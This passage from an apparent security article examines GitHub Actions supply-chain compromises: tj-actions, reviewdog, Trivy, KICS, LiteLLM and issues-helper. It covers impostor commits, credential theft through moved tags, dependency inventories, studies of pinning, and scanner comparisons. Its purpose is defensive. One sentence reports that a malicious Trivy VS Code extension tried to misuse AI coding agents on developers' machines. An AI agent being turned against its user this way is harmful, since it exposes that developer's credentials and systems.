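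The same tool would have had less to detect in the attack on reviewdog three days earlier. There the attacker put all the hostile code in the installation script, which downloaded nothing, and the stolen secrets left through GitHub's own logs rather than over an unusual connection. The compromise went unnoticed for more than five days, until the independent researcher Adnan Khan looked for the origin of the `changed-files` attack and published his evidence on 17 March. If the attacker had built the `changed-files` attack the same way, StepSecurity might have had no connection to flag.

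### Pipelines that called the action by hash

Teams that had pinned `changed-files` to a commit hash before 14 March kept running the code they had chosen. According to Wiz, the one exception was customers who changed their pin to the hostile commit's hash during the attack.

People could do this without meaning to, because few teams keep their hashes up to date by hand. They leave it to a bot such as Renovate, and by convention they write the version beside the hash in a comment. When a tag moves, the bot finds that the hash in the file no longer matches the tag and proposes a correction. During the attack, a proposal for a team on version 45.0.7 would have looked roughly like this:

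```diff
- uses: tj-actions/changed-files@<genuine commit>  # v45.0.7
+ uses: tj-actions/changed-files@<hostile commit>  # v45.0.7
```

The version is the same on both lines, and only the 40-character commit hash differs. Renovate's maintainer confirms that the genuine bot began proposing updates to the hostile commit, as it would for any outdated dependency. Some projects had configured it to merge such updates automatically, which is not the default.

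A team that left Renovate's pull request unmerged may still have run the hostile code. Many projects run their checks on every pull request, and if those checks included `changed-files`, they used the version Renovate proposed. Renovate's pull requests usually come from a branch in the project's own repository, so GitHub doesn't apply the limits it places on forks. It is unclear how many teams ran the code this way.

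GitHub's clean-up of the tags on 15 March repaired every file that called the action by tag, but it did not help teams that had accepted the update, because their files named the hostile commit by its hash. OSV told anyone with such a file to change it immediately.

Most users had not pinned the action to a commit hash. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026), a retrospective on the blog nesbitt.io, describes all 23,000 repositories as calling `changed-files` by tag, which is a slight overstatement. GitGuardian examined about 85,000 changes to workflow files that mentioned the action, made over six months in 14,000 repositories, and found a commit hash in 30% of the changes.

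### How many projects the attack reached

More than 23,000 repositories used `changed-files`. This figure does not show how many ran it during the attack or how many had secrets leaked, although SC Media reported that secrets leaked from all of them.

Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, of which 614 ran the relevant workflow in the period the company examined. Some of those were unaffected because they had named a commit hash or had run before the attacker moved the tags. Secrets were printed in the logs of 218 repositories, 4% of those that referred to the action. Most of the secrets were GitHub's temporary tokens.

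In its own search of public logs, GitGuardian counted 1,104 workflow runs during the attack and found signs of the hostile code in 276 of them. Those 276 runs exposed 603 secrets, of which 466 were temporary tokens that expire when a job ends or after 24 hours at most. The rest included keys for Amazon's cloud, credentials for the software registry Docker Hub and personal GitHub tokens like the ones the attacker had used to move from project to project. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm only 1% of them as still working. By then the owners of 237 repositories had deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the count of leaks is probably too low. GitGuardian also thinks logs are a clumsy way to collect temporary tokens in bulk before they expire, which it takes as a hint that the attacker was after one particular repository.

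Both counts cover only public logs. A private project that ran the action also printed its secrets, but only people with access to the project could see them. The counts are probably also lower because the attack fell on a Friday evening and Saturday in Europe, when fewer developers are at work.

Gil and colleagues took a different approach, asking how far an attacker could have gone from `reviewdog/action-setup`. They searched for the actions that depended on it, then for the actions that depended on those, and counted the public repositories that relied directly on the actions at each level:

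| Level | The repositories counted depend directly on | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `reviewdog/action-setup` | 3,047 |
| 1 | actions that depend on `action-setup`, such as `eslint-changed-files` | 4,941 |
| 2 | actions that depend on a level 1 action, such as `changed-files` | 70,538 |
| 3 | actions that depend on a level 2 action | 159,986 |

SecurityWeek reported the last row as roughly 160,000 projects "using the compromised action directly or indirectly", which is misleading for most of them. The tree counts an action as dependent on another if it calls the other in its published code or uses it only in its own pipeline, as `changed-files` did. In the second case, downstream users don't automatically run the compromised code. The attacker first has to find a token in the pipeline, steal it and use it to alter the next action. They did that once, between levels 1 and 2, which increased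 their potential reach from a few thousand repositories to tens of thousands.

The tree is an incomplete map of potential victims. It leaves out private repositories, and the search returned only partial results. Gil and colleagues also drew it several days after the attack, when some projects had already removed the actions. They could not establish whether the attacker had singled out any organisation besides Coinbase.

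## Trivy, 2026: a security scanner hijacked, and commits that only looked official

On 19 March 2026, a year after the tj-actions attack, someone moved 76 of the 77 version tags of `aquasecurity/trivy-action` to code that stole credentials. Teams use the action in their pipelines to run Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner, which checks software for known vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and passwords left in files. An attacker had broken into the project nearly three weeks earlier. Aqua had noticed, told its users and replaced its credentials, but the attacker kept some access.

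### A credential rotation that left a way in

The first break-in used the same trigger that had let an outsider into SpotBugs. On 28 February, according to StepSecurity, a bot called hackerbot-claw exploited a `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a personal access token. The attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete every release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and publish a suspicious version of Trivy's VS Code extension. Snyk adds that the extension tried to misuse AI coding agents on developers' machines, and that the attacker took more credentials from Trivy's pipelines.

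Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and began to cancel and replace its credentials. In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a notice it updated until 1 April, the company concedes that this rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and left the attacker with credentials that still worked.

The project's formal advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), explains that the maintainers did not revoke all the credentials at once. Replacing them took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new ones.

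Suppose a thief holds two of a project's tokens, A and B. On Monday the maintainers cancel A and store its replacement among the repository's secrets, but they don't cancel B until Wednesday. If B can push to the repository, the thief can use it on Tuesday to run a workflow that reads the new A, much as the SpotBugs attacker collected that project's secrets. When the maintainers cancel B, they believe they have finished, but the thief still has the new A. The maintainers describe this as a possibility, not an established fact. A project can prevent it by cancelling every credential before issuing new ones, though its releases and automated chores then stop until the work is done.

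### Seventy-six tags in one evening

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker moved the tags of `trivy-action` and all seven tags of `setup-trivy`, the action that installs the scanner. At the same time they used the project's automation account, aqua-bot, to release a hostile version of Trivy itself. Three days later they published two more. The advisory gives these times:

| Component | What the attacker changed | When users could get hostile code (UTC) |
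|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action` | 76 of 77 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 |
| `setup-trivy` | all 7 tags | 19 March 17:43 to 21:44 |
| Trivy program | new version 0.69.4 | 19 March 18:22 to 21:42 |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub | new versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 |

Aqua says it contained the attack at 20:38 on 19 March, but by the times in the advisory, the `trivy-action` tags remained malicious for another nine hours. The attack took place on a Thursday afternoon and evening in the United States, when far more pipelines run than on the Friday night of the tj-actions attack.

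The images of 22 March had no matching release on GitHub. The attacker pushed them straight to Docker Hub with credentials stolen separately. Aqua found that the attacker had also tried to plant workflows in three of its repositories to collect more credentials, including those for Docker Hub, but has not confirmed that the attempt succeeded. About six hours after the images appeared, the attacker made some of Aqua's internal repositories public, and Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first clean-up. The project then reset everything. Writing for the project, itaysk (2026) stated in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* that no earlier credential still works, and apologised that the team "failed to adequately protect its supply chain".

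The attacker disguised the moved tags more carefully than the tj-actions attacker, who had pointed all the tags to one commit. Each moved tag now pointed to its own commit, which copied the author, dates and message of the genuine commit it replaced. Someone who looked up a version from 2021 would have found a commit dated 2021, apparently by the right developer, with the right pull request number.

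Aqua Security lists several signs that the commits were forged. GitHub had signed the original commits when the maintainers merged them, but the copies had no signature. Each copy kept the original's date, but its parent commit was from March 2026. Each copy also changed only one file, while the original had changed several. A person who already suspected the tag could find all of this in a few minutes, but the runner checks none of it before executing the code.

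One tag, `0.35.0`, still pointed to genuine code. The maintainers credit GitHub's immutable releases, which lock a release's tag and files on publication and which they had switched on for the action on 4 March. Aqua's notice also offers a different reason, that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attacker had built the forgeries and changing the newest release might have attracted attention.

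The same feature then made recovery harder for the maintainers. GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge beside the hostile tags, and Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags and then published releases to lock them in place. The maintainers deleted the tags but could not create new ones with the same names, so they republished most of the old versions with a `v` in front. A pipeline that called `trivy-action@0.34.0` now has to call `trivy-action@v0.34.0`. After the tj-actions attack, by contrast, GitHub repaired the tags, so most users had nothing to edit.

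Pipelines that pinned `trivy-action` to the hash of a safe commit were protected, with two exceptions. Commits from before 9 April 2025 did not pin the action's own call to `setup-trivy`, so pipelines pinned to them fetched the malicious `setup-trivy` if they ran during a four-hour period on 19 March. Pipelines that set the action's version option to "latest" were also at risk whatever their pin, because the genuine action would have downloaded Trivy 0.69.4.

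### What people expect a scanner to do

Codecov's uploader needed at most one secret, so it would have been strange for it to search for cloud keys. A scanner has good reasons to look almost everywhere. It needs a login to check private container images, reads configuration files that describe a company's servers, and searches for passwords that developers accidentally left in files. Companies also tend to run the same scanner on every project, often because a security team requires it. Whoever controls the scanner therefore gets wide access in many pipelines, and users have little reason to be suspicious when it opens a file of credentials.

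The attacker kept the scan working, so users got their usual report. Roughly the first half of the altered 204-line `trivy-action` script stole data, and the second half was the genuine scanning code. On GitHub's own machines, the script read secrets from the runner's memory, and on machines that companies operate themselves, it searched more than 50 locations for cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

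The script encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that imitated Aqua's, with two letters swapped. StepSecurity had caught the tj-actions attack because pipelines contacted an address they did not normally use. A person reviewing a Trivy job's connections could easily have mistaken the imitation address for the scanner's normal traffic, though a program comparing it with a list of known addresses would not have.

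If the connection failed and the job had a personal access token, the script created a public repository named `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account and left the encrypted data there. Aqua told users to search for a repository with that name. Outsiders cannot count victims the way GitGuardian did in 2025, because the stolen secrets did not appear in readable form in public logs.

The malicious Trivy program also affected people who ran the scanner by hand. Outside GitHub Actions, it installed a second program on the developer's machine that regularly checked a server for more code. Removing Trivy left that program in place, so Aqua published instructions for finding and deleting it.

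Aqua has found no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. Those products use a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the public one, and Aqua's staff review the security of each new version before adding it. Users who called the public action by tag received changes without that delay.

### From Trivy to KICS and LiteLLM

On 23 March the security company Wiz reported a similar compromise of the GitHub action for KICS, a tool that checks cloud infrastructure configuration files for unsafe settings. KICS belongs to Checkmarx, although Aqua's notice mistakenly calls it an Aqua product. Wiz attributed the attack to TeamPCP, a name that also appeared in a comment in the code that stolen credentials passed through in the Trivy attack. Aqua thinks the group's involvement is plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but warns that the comment could be meant to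 mislead. A team that switched to KICS in response to the Trivy news could have been exposed to the second compromise.

A day later the attack reached LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to call models from different companies. Two hostile versions appeared on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers believed that the attackers had got in through the Trivy scan in the project's pipeline. If so, LiteLLM's users received hostile code because of a scanner they may never have run, just as users of `changed-files` had depended on reviewdog.

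Aqua warned in the same weeks that attackers were using stolen publishing tokens to spread malware through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud*, a post by scaveza on the security company Tenable's forum, describes how TeamPCP's campaign in npm and PyPI sustains itself. The malware steals credentials from a pipeline, uses them to publish malicious versions of whatever packages that pipeline can release, and so reaches the pipelines that install those packages. The tj-actions attacker chose each token and target individually. Malware that does this automatically can spread much faster, and the attackers don't need to know in advance which projects it will reach.

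### A stranger's commit under GitHub's name

The attacker built Trivy 0.69.4 without adding any hostile code to the project's main branch. According to GitHub's advisory, they pushed a commit that changed Trivy's release workflow. It replaced the reference to `actions/checkout`, which copies the project's files onto the runner, with the hash of a different commit, and it switched off a validation step. The new checkout commit fetched hostile source files, and the pipeline compiled them into the release and published it through all the usual channels. People who built Trivy from the source on the main branch got a clean program.

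The altered workflow still called GitHub's own checkout action by a full commit hash, but GitHub had not written that commit. It was an impostor commit, like the one behind reviewdog's moved `v1` tag.

GitHub serves such commits under the original project's name because it stores a project and its forks together:

```
   actions/checkout                 stranger/checkout
   (GitHub's project)               (a fork of it)
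            \                          /
             v                        v
      +-----------------------------------------+
      |  one shared store of commits, by hash   |
      |    3d3c42e5...  published by GitHub     |
      |    70379aad...  pushed by a stranger    |
      +-----------------------------------------+
```

This arrangement lets GitHub create a fork quickly, without copying every file, and lets maintainers fetch a stranger's proposal from their own project to test it. It also means that a request for commit `70379aad` of `actions/checkout` succeeds, even though nobody at GitHub reviewed or merged that commit.

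On 7 September 2022, engineers at the security company Chainguard found that a GitHub workflow naming an official action could run code from a fork. They reported this to GitHub the next day and published it 180 days later in *What the fork?*, which introduced the term "imposter commits". They demonstrated it with a short workflow that called `actions/checkout` by the hash of a commit from a fork, and GitHub ran it.

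Someone had already exploited the shared store for a prank in 2020. Using the name of Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, they added what looked like the company's source code to a fork of `github/dmca`, the repository where GitHub publishes copyright complaints. The commit appeared to be part of GitHub's own repository, and journalists speculated that someone had broken into the company. GitHub confirmed that nobody had. The code was a version of its software it had already distributed to customers.

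The prank worked partly because Git accepts whatever author name a person types, and the Trivy attacker took advantage of this too. According to ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, the false checkout commit carried the name of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel. The same site's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that the attacker made a second impostor commit in Trivy's own name, duplicating an earlier genuine contribution by the developer DmitriyLewen.

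### A rule that asks only for a hash

Many organisations restrict the actions that their pipelines may call. Suppose one has two rules: the action must belong to GitHub, and the pipeline must call it by a full commit hash. The rules would treat these three calls as follows, if the last two name the same hostile commit:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7                  # refused: a tag, not a hash
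- uses: stranger/checkout@<hostile commit>   # refused: not GitHub's action
- uses: actions/checkout@<hostile commit>    # accepted
```

The second and third lines run the same code. GitHub applies the ownership rule to the name before the @ sign, and Chainguard found that GitHub treats the impostor commit as part of the named project. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that when an organisation requires hashes, GitHub checks that the reference has the 40 characters of a full hash, not that the commit belongs to the project. Together, the two rules block the only line that calls code GitHub published.

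The Hacker News adds that the Trivy attacker labelled the false checkout commit as a security fix, and that teams that pinned it would have "passed every check". The article promotes a webinar by Chainguard, which offers its own catalogue of vetted actions, and the claim is slightly overstated. GitHub's website displays a warning above any commit that belongs to no branch of the project. Chainguard's free tool clank searches workflows for impostor commits, and StepSecurity's software flags them when they run, but teams that relied on the hash rule alone would have had no warning.

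Legitimate projects also trigger the warning on GitHub's website, which makes it weaker evidence of an impostor commit. StepSecurity found that many popular actions publish releases from commits that belong to no branch. A reviewer who has ignored the warning for several genuine actions may well ignore it for an impostor.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a commit came from the official repository either, because GitHub uses the same key to sign commits made through its website in any repository. Chainguard concludes that a signature would help only if it identified the repository, which is hard to arrange in practice. GitHub's lockfiles instead accept only commits that exist on a branch of the source repository.

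Chainguard expected that an attacker would have to persuade someone to put the impostor commit's hash in a workflow, probably through phishing or a careless approval. At the time it knew of no real attacks. In the later reviewdog and Trivy attacks, the attackers had already stolen push access to the projects, so they did not need to persuade a reviewer. They kept hostile code off the projects' branches by putting it in impostor commits, then moved tags to point to those commits.

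### Hostile tags that came back

Two months after Trivy, an attacker used the same method on `actions-cool/issues-helper`, an action that automates issue chores such as adding comments and labels. Sharma (2026), in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised*, reports that on 18 May 2026 the attacker pointed all of the action's 53 tags to impostor commits. Each tag had its own commit, with a message in the maintainer's usual style, but the attacker created all 53 within 3 minutes and 16 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, the attacker began on a second action from the same organisation, `maintain-one-comment`, and created impostor commits for its 15 tags in 39 seconds.

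The code read secrets from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside server. Philipp Burckhardt of Socket told The Hacker News that malicious npm packages had used the same server, so Socket treated the attack as part of the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign. He was cautious about how the attacker had first gained access.

GitHub disabled both repositories on 19 May, so runners could no longer download the actions and every job that called them failed during preparation. Nobody removed the hostile tags, so the old references worked again when the repositories became available on 16 September. *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026) reported Socket's discovery of this eight days later.

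The attacker did not have to do anything for this second round. Antipov (2026), in *Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты*, a Russian account of Socket's findings, explains that projects often run these actions daily or whenever someone opens an issue. A workflow that had failed since May and still called `issues-helper@v2.2.1` would have fetched the malicious code on its next run, and its maintainers would have thought it was simply working again.

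GitHub had disabled both repositories again by 25 September. Socket could not establish why they had come back, or whether their owners had asked for it. About 15,000 repositories depend on `issues-helper`, but Socket did not determine how many called it by tag, so it is unknown how many ran hostile code in those nine days. Socket advised removing both actions or pinning them to a reviewed commit from before 18 May, and replacing every secret that a workflow calling them by tag could have accessed since 16 September.

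## Listing every piece of outside code a pipeline runs

A team that read Socket's warning about `actions-cool/issues-helper` first had to find out whether any of its pipelines ran the action. Searching the pipeline files for the name finds direct calls but misses pipelines that reach the action through another one. Developers who install JavaScript packages can run one command that lists every package a project depends on and what brought it in. GitHub Actions had no such command when Nesbitt (2025), in *github actions package manager*, compared it with five package managers, so teams had to read each action's source by hand.

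### The procedure

1. Read every file in the project's `.github/workflows` folder and write down each call, with its owner, name and reference. Mark the loose references, meaning tags and branches.
2. Open the definition of each action, at the version the file calls, and add the actions it calls in turn. Repeat until no new calls appear.
3. Add reusable workflows, which are whole pipeline files that a job can call from another repository, and go through each one as in steps 1 and 2.
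4. Add the container images in which some jobs and actions run.
5. Add the packages that commands install during the run.
6. Add the scripts and programs that any step downloads, including the steps inside actions.
7. Do the same for the pipeline files on older branches from which the team still builds.

Step 2 repeats what the runner does when a job starts. According to Nesbitt, who read the source code, the runner asks GitHub which commit each reference points to, downloads that commit and opens the action's definition. If the action consists of further steps, the runner fetches the actions those steps call, up to ten levels deep. It downloads an action again for every place that calls it, so one pipeline can run two versions of the same action. An inventory should therefore record each action's name and every route to it. Actions that are JavaScript programs or container images have no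 further calls in their definitions, but they can still download code while they run.

Reusable workflows are easy to overlook because few projects use them. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found them in 3.1% of the 382 workflows they examined closely. In May 2026, Nesbitt scanned the workflows of Python packages for ones that stored a long-lived publishing password, and missed `mistralai`, which published its releases through a shared workflow in another repository. Attackers released malicious versions of `mistralai` that same month. *github actions security in python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026), which describes the scan, relies on zizmor, a free program by William Woodruff that checks workflow files for security weaknesses.

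A version number in an install command fixes the version of the named package but not the versions of its dependencies. The zizmor *Audit Rules* give the example of `npm install foo@1.2.3`, which still lets the installer choose current versions of the packages that `foo` needs. The zizmor rule that looks for such commands covers only JavaScript and Ruby tools, so a team has to search for Python's `pip install` commands on its own.

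The inventory should also cover cached files, since pipelines often save packages and build results to speed up later runs. In December 2024 an attacker used a pull request to plant altered files in the cache of Ultralytics, a popular Python package. The project's release pipeline then restored those files and built a cryptocurrency miner into two published versions.

Some of the listed workflows will no longer be in use. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) found current run records for only 765 of 946 public repositories that had run workflows in the past. Run records can help a team decide which files to check first. A disabled workflow should stay on the list, because the tags it uses may point to different code by the time someone re-enables it.

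### Three calls, thirteen entries

The invented workflow below tests a Python project, builds its package and publishes its website.

```yaml
name: Release
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  release:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: make test
      - uses: pypa/cibuildwheel@<commit hash>
      - uses: example-org/upload-site@v2
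        with:
          key: ${{ secrets.CLOUD_KEY }}
```

The action `pypa/cibuildwheel` is real, and about 2,700 publishing workflows use it to build installable files of a Python package for several operating systems. Nesbitt found that its definition does little more than start a Python program, which downloads seven tools from seven different hosts without checking any of them against an expected hash. The other two branches of the list are invented. In one, `upload-site` calls `another-org/setup-uploader@v1`, as before, and `setup-uploader` downloads the newest release of the uploader program. In the other, `make test` installs the project's test packages from a public registry.

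| Outside code | What brings it in | What selects the version | Where a reviewer could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `actions/checkout` | pipeline file | tag `v7` | pipeline file |
| `pypa/cibuildwheel` | pipeline file | commit hash | pipeline file |
| `example-org/upload-site` | pipeline file | tag `v2` | pipeline file |
| `another-org/setup-uploader` | `upload-site` | tag `v1` | definition of `upload-site` |
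| Uploader program | `setup-uploader` | newest release | only at run time |
| CPython, PyPy, GraalPy, virtualenv, Node.js, NuGet, python-build-standalone (seven entries) | `cibuildwheel` | the action's Python code | only at run time |
| Test packages and the packages they need | `make test` | the registry | only at run time |

The pipeline file pins the code of only one entry, `cibuildwheel`, and seven of the ten entries missing from the file come in through that action. A reviewer could find the names of those seven tools in the Python code of `cibuildwheel`, but not which file each host would send on the day of the run. A run that builds for one operating system may need only some of the tools.

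Programs can now compile part of such a list. *Community tools bring lockfile support to github actions* (Nesbitt, 2025) describes two that follow calls from action to action. They would find the four actions in the example but not the nine downloads. GitHub's lockfile tool, `gh-actions-lock`, is also meant to record actions called by other actions. *Brew install actions checkout* (Nesbitt, 2026) described it as a preview in August. If a check runs as a step inside the pipeline, the runner has already downloaded every action by then, and a JavaScript action's clean-up code runs even if the check fails.

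### Pipeline files on older branches

Many projects keep a branch for each released version so they can keep fixing it after a newer version comes out. Every branch has its own copy of the pipeline files, and GitHub uses that copy when someone pushes a change to the branch. A team that pins an action on `main` may therefore still call it by tag when building older releases.

In *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by running zizmor on workflow files before and after each of 1.9 million commits. They counted a commit as a security fix if it removed at least one weakness and added none, which gave 69,865 fixes in 24,238 projects. They then checked the current state of the projects' 474,490 release branches. The workflow file was absent from 36% of the branches, and the weakness was gone from 17% and remained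 in 47%. Among branches that contained the file, 74% still had the weakness, and the share was 92% for loose references.

Deliberate repairs were rare. Ma and colleagues could identify only 19,476 branches that someone had probably fixed on purpose, typically eight months after the fix on the main branch.

Some of these branches are harmless because nobody builds from them. But in a sample of 600 release branches, 54% of the vulnerable ones had received a commit in the previous two years. Projects with hundreds of branches make up a large share of the total. 30% of projects had at least one release branch that a fix had not reached, which is probably a better measure of how many teams have the problem.

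Copying the fix to other branches often fails because the files have diverged. On more than 60% of the unrepaired branches, the part of the file that the original fix changed no longer existed. Ma and colleagues built a tool that matches jobs and steps by their content. It produced a repair that passed a new scan for 68% of 12,000 files, compared with 18% for plain copying. They reported 176 of these repairs to projects, and maintainers confirmed or fixed 44.

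GitHub has removed one danger of old branches. According to zizmor's documentation, a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger ran the workflow file from the pull request's target branch, so a stranger could choose an abandoned branch with a vulnerable file. Nesbitt reports that since November 2025 GitHub has always used the file from the default branch.

### How common loose references are

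Studies of pinning give very different figures, mostly because they count different things.

Abrokwah and Ghaleb studied 382 workflows from Java, Python and C++ projects with at least ten stars and 50 recorded runs. Of these workflows, 93.7% used a tag reference at least once, 6.3% used a commit hash and 12.6% used a branch. One workflow can use several styles, so the first two figures add up to 100% only by chance. Hashes were most common in Java projects, at 15.8%, and least common in Python projects, at 2.7%.

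The May 2026 scan of Python packages was much larger, but it covered well under half of PyPI because only about 387,000 of the registry's roughly 864,000 packages list a GitHub repository. Nesbitt tried to copy all the listed repositories, succeeded for about 80%, and ran zizmor on the 152,000 that had workflows. About 86,000 repositories, or 91% of those that used third-party actions, called at least one by a movable reference.

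The first study counts a workflow as using a hash even if it pins only one action out of ten, while the second counts a repository as loose even if it pins nine. Both still suggest that an attacker could reach a large majority of projects by moving a tag.

*An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture of pinning to commit hashes. It covers more than 49,000 repositories from November 2019 to August 2025. In version updates made by bots such as Renovate and GitHub's own Dependabot, commit hashes were almost as frequent as version tags, at 239,000 against 242,000. But projects that use update bots are probably more careful than average. Hashes also need more updates, because a floating tag such as `@v5` picks up new releases without an edit, so counting edits makes pinning look more common than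 it is.

News of an attack has only a limited effect on how projects reference outside code. Among PyPI's most critical packages, the number of loose references that zizmor reported fell by 15% in April 2026, in the weeks after the Trivy compromise, then rose slightly by 11 May. A month after that compromise, 403 Python packages still called `trivy-action` by tag. A year after the tj-actions attack, 336 still called `changed-files` by a movable reference.

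An inventory is most useful when it also records which actions share a job with valuable credentials. Nesbitt did this for jobs that upload packages to PyPI. The action `softprops/action-gh-release`, which an individual developer maintains, ran in 2,448 of them, and 94% of its uses were unpinned. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner ran in 144 of the jobs and was unpinned in 2.4% of those, so people who install a security tool evidently also tend to pin their actions.

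### Nine scanners on the same files

Fares and colleagues first published their scanner comparison in January 2026 and later revised it. They started with 30 programs and kept nine that were free, maintained and able to run on an ordinary computer. Actionlint, poutine, scorecard and zizmor each cover many weaknesses. Of the other five, frizbee, pinny and scharf check only for loose references, ggshield checks for passwords written into files, and semgrep checks for command injection and dangerous triggers.

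The team ran all nine on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories owned by nine large technology companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and NVIDIA. To judge accuracy, they also labelled 54 of the workflows by hand. They found 448 weaknesses in these, of which 330 were loose references. Five scanners report loose references:

| Scanner | Loose references reported in all 2,722 workflows | Share of reports that were correct (54 workflows) | Share of real cases found (54 workflows) |
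|---|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 11,347 | 89% | 98% |
| scharf | 10,202 | 99% | 90% |
| pinny | 9,811 | 99% | 87% |
| frizbee | 8,020 | 100% | 73% |
| zizmor | 2,003 | 100% | 14% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each program counts. Scorecard includes package installers, and scharf includes commented-out lines. Frizbee skips calls to branches named `main` or `master`, although those references change most often.

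The low figure for zizmor probably reflects the age of the version tested. Fares and colleagues used one from June 2025. Zizmor's *Release Notes* show that versions before 1.20.0 accepted tags on GitHub's own actions, which are among the most widely used. Later versions require a hash for every action by default, so the 14% is a poor guide to the current program.

The scanners also gave different results for dangerous triggers. Poutine reported 201 cases and zizmor 196, but zizmor flags the trigger itself, while poutine flags a trigger only when it is combined with something unsafe. Scorecard and semgrep, which check for narrower combinations, reported 16 and 15. The hand-labelled sample contained only three real cases, too few to show which approach works best.

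Fares and colleagues tested zizmor and poutine on the seven weaknesses that both tools cover. Zizmor found 59% of the real cases, but only 23% of its reports were correct. Poutine found 11%, and 57% of its reports were correct. Ma and colleagues tested a newer version of zizmor on 200 files, where it found 99% of the cases and 97% of its reports were correct. The newer version explains some of the gap between zizmor's two sets of results, but the difference in method probably explains more. Fares and colleagues labelled the files first, using their own list of weaknesses. Ma and colleagues judged zizmor's findings and then looked for anything it had missed, which suits zizmor's rules better.

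Fares and colleagues recommend actionlint and poutine as a minimum, and a scanner for loose references only at the next level. Neither actionlint nor poutine reports loose references, the weakness that exposed users of `changed-files` and `trivy-action`, so a team worried about third-party steps should start with a scanner that does. Speed is no obstacle, since most of the nine scanners took less than half a second per file, though semgrep took about 28 seconds.

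A scanner can also fail on a file without the team noticing. Zizmor crashed on 45 of the 41,253 workflows that the security company Trail of Bits ran it on, according to the company's *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026). Trail of Bits reported the faults and contributed fixes, but a team should still compare the list of scanned files with its inventory.

### Which attacks a scan could have flagged

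Each of the GitHub Actions compromises described so far began with or spread through a weakness that zizmor has a rule for. Nesbitt links the dangerous-trigger rule to the break-ins at SpotBugs and Trivy, and the loose-reference rule to every workflow that called `changed-files` or `trivy-action` by tag.

Nesbitt's scan flagged a vulnerable line in a workflow of `elementary-data`, a Python package, three weeks before an attacker exploited it. The line inserted the text of comments into a shell command. In April 2026 a stranger posted a comment on a pull request, the workflow ran it as code, and a malicious version of the package was on PyPI within ten minutes.

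A warning like that is hard to pick out because the same rule flagged about 21,000 repositories. Nesbitt narrowed these to 1,396 where an outsider could control the inserted text, then to 99 whose triggers always expose secrets, and finally to ten where the same job held a stored PyPI password and a token that could write to the project. Zizmor checks only the files, not the project settings that might block the attack, so its totals are an upper limit on the number of vulnerable projects.

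Scanners mainly examine the actions a pipeline calls directly, as Fares and colleagues note, and are weaker on the code those actions run in turn. The `cibuildwheel` project scans its own workflows with zizmor and had one minor finding, even though its action downloads seven unchecked tools. Zizmor 1.25.0 has since added a rule for actions that install a tool without a fixed version. A check for unpinned references would also have passed any pipeline that pinned Codecov's action in 2021, even though the pinned action still downloaded the altered script. Users of `changed-files` would not have found its link to reviewdog by scanning their own files, and Unit 42 mapped that link only after the attack.

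No scanner in the comparison checks whether the called code is malicious. Scanning a pipeline that called `changed-files@v45.0.7` would have produced the same report on 13 March 2025, when the tag was genuine, and on 15 March, when it pointed to code that stole secrets, because the pipeline file had not changed. Zizmor has a rule that flags actions with known vulnerabilities, but the rule works only after someone has published an advisory.

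Two of zizmor's rules do use information from outside the file. One checks whether a pinned hash is an impostor commit, and could have flagged the false `actions/checkout` call in Trivy's release workflow if someone had scanned the commit containing that workflow before the pipeline ran. The other compares a pinned hash with the version written beside it in a comment. While an attacker controls a tag, this second rule passes the hostile hash and reports the genuine one, going wrong in the same way as Renovate's proposals did during the tj-actions attack.

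## Fixing each step to the code that was reviewed

Scanning a pipeline file can't reveal that a tag has moved, because the file stays the same. To keep running the code it reviewed, a team needs a reference that outsiders can't redirect or a copy that they can't change. The table compares four ways to do this against an ordinary version tag.

| Choice | What it guarantees | What it costs | Who must act |
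|---|---|---|---|
| Version tag, such as `@v2.1.0` | Nothing about the code | No effort until someone moves the tag | Nobody |
| Commit hash in the pipeline file | The action's own files stay the same | Unreadable references and an edit for every update | The pipeline's team |
| Immutable release | That version's tag and attached files can't change | A faulty release needs a new version number | The action's maintainers |
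| Own copy | The code changes only when the team changes it | The team must fetch and review every fix | The pipeline's team |
| Lockfile | Every action runs at a recorded commit, including actions called by other actions | A second file to regenerate and review | The pipeline's team |

### How often tags move

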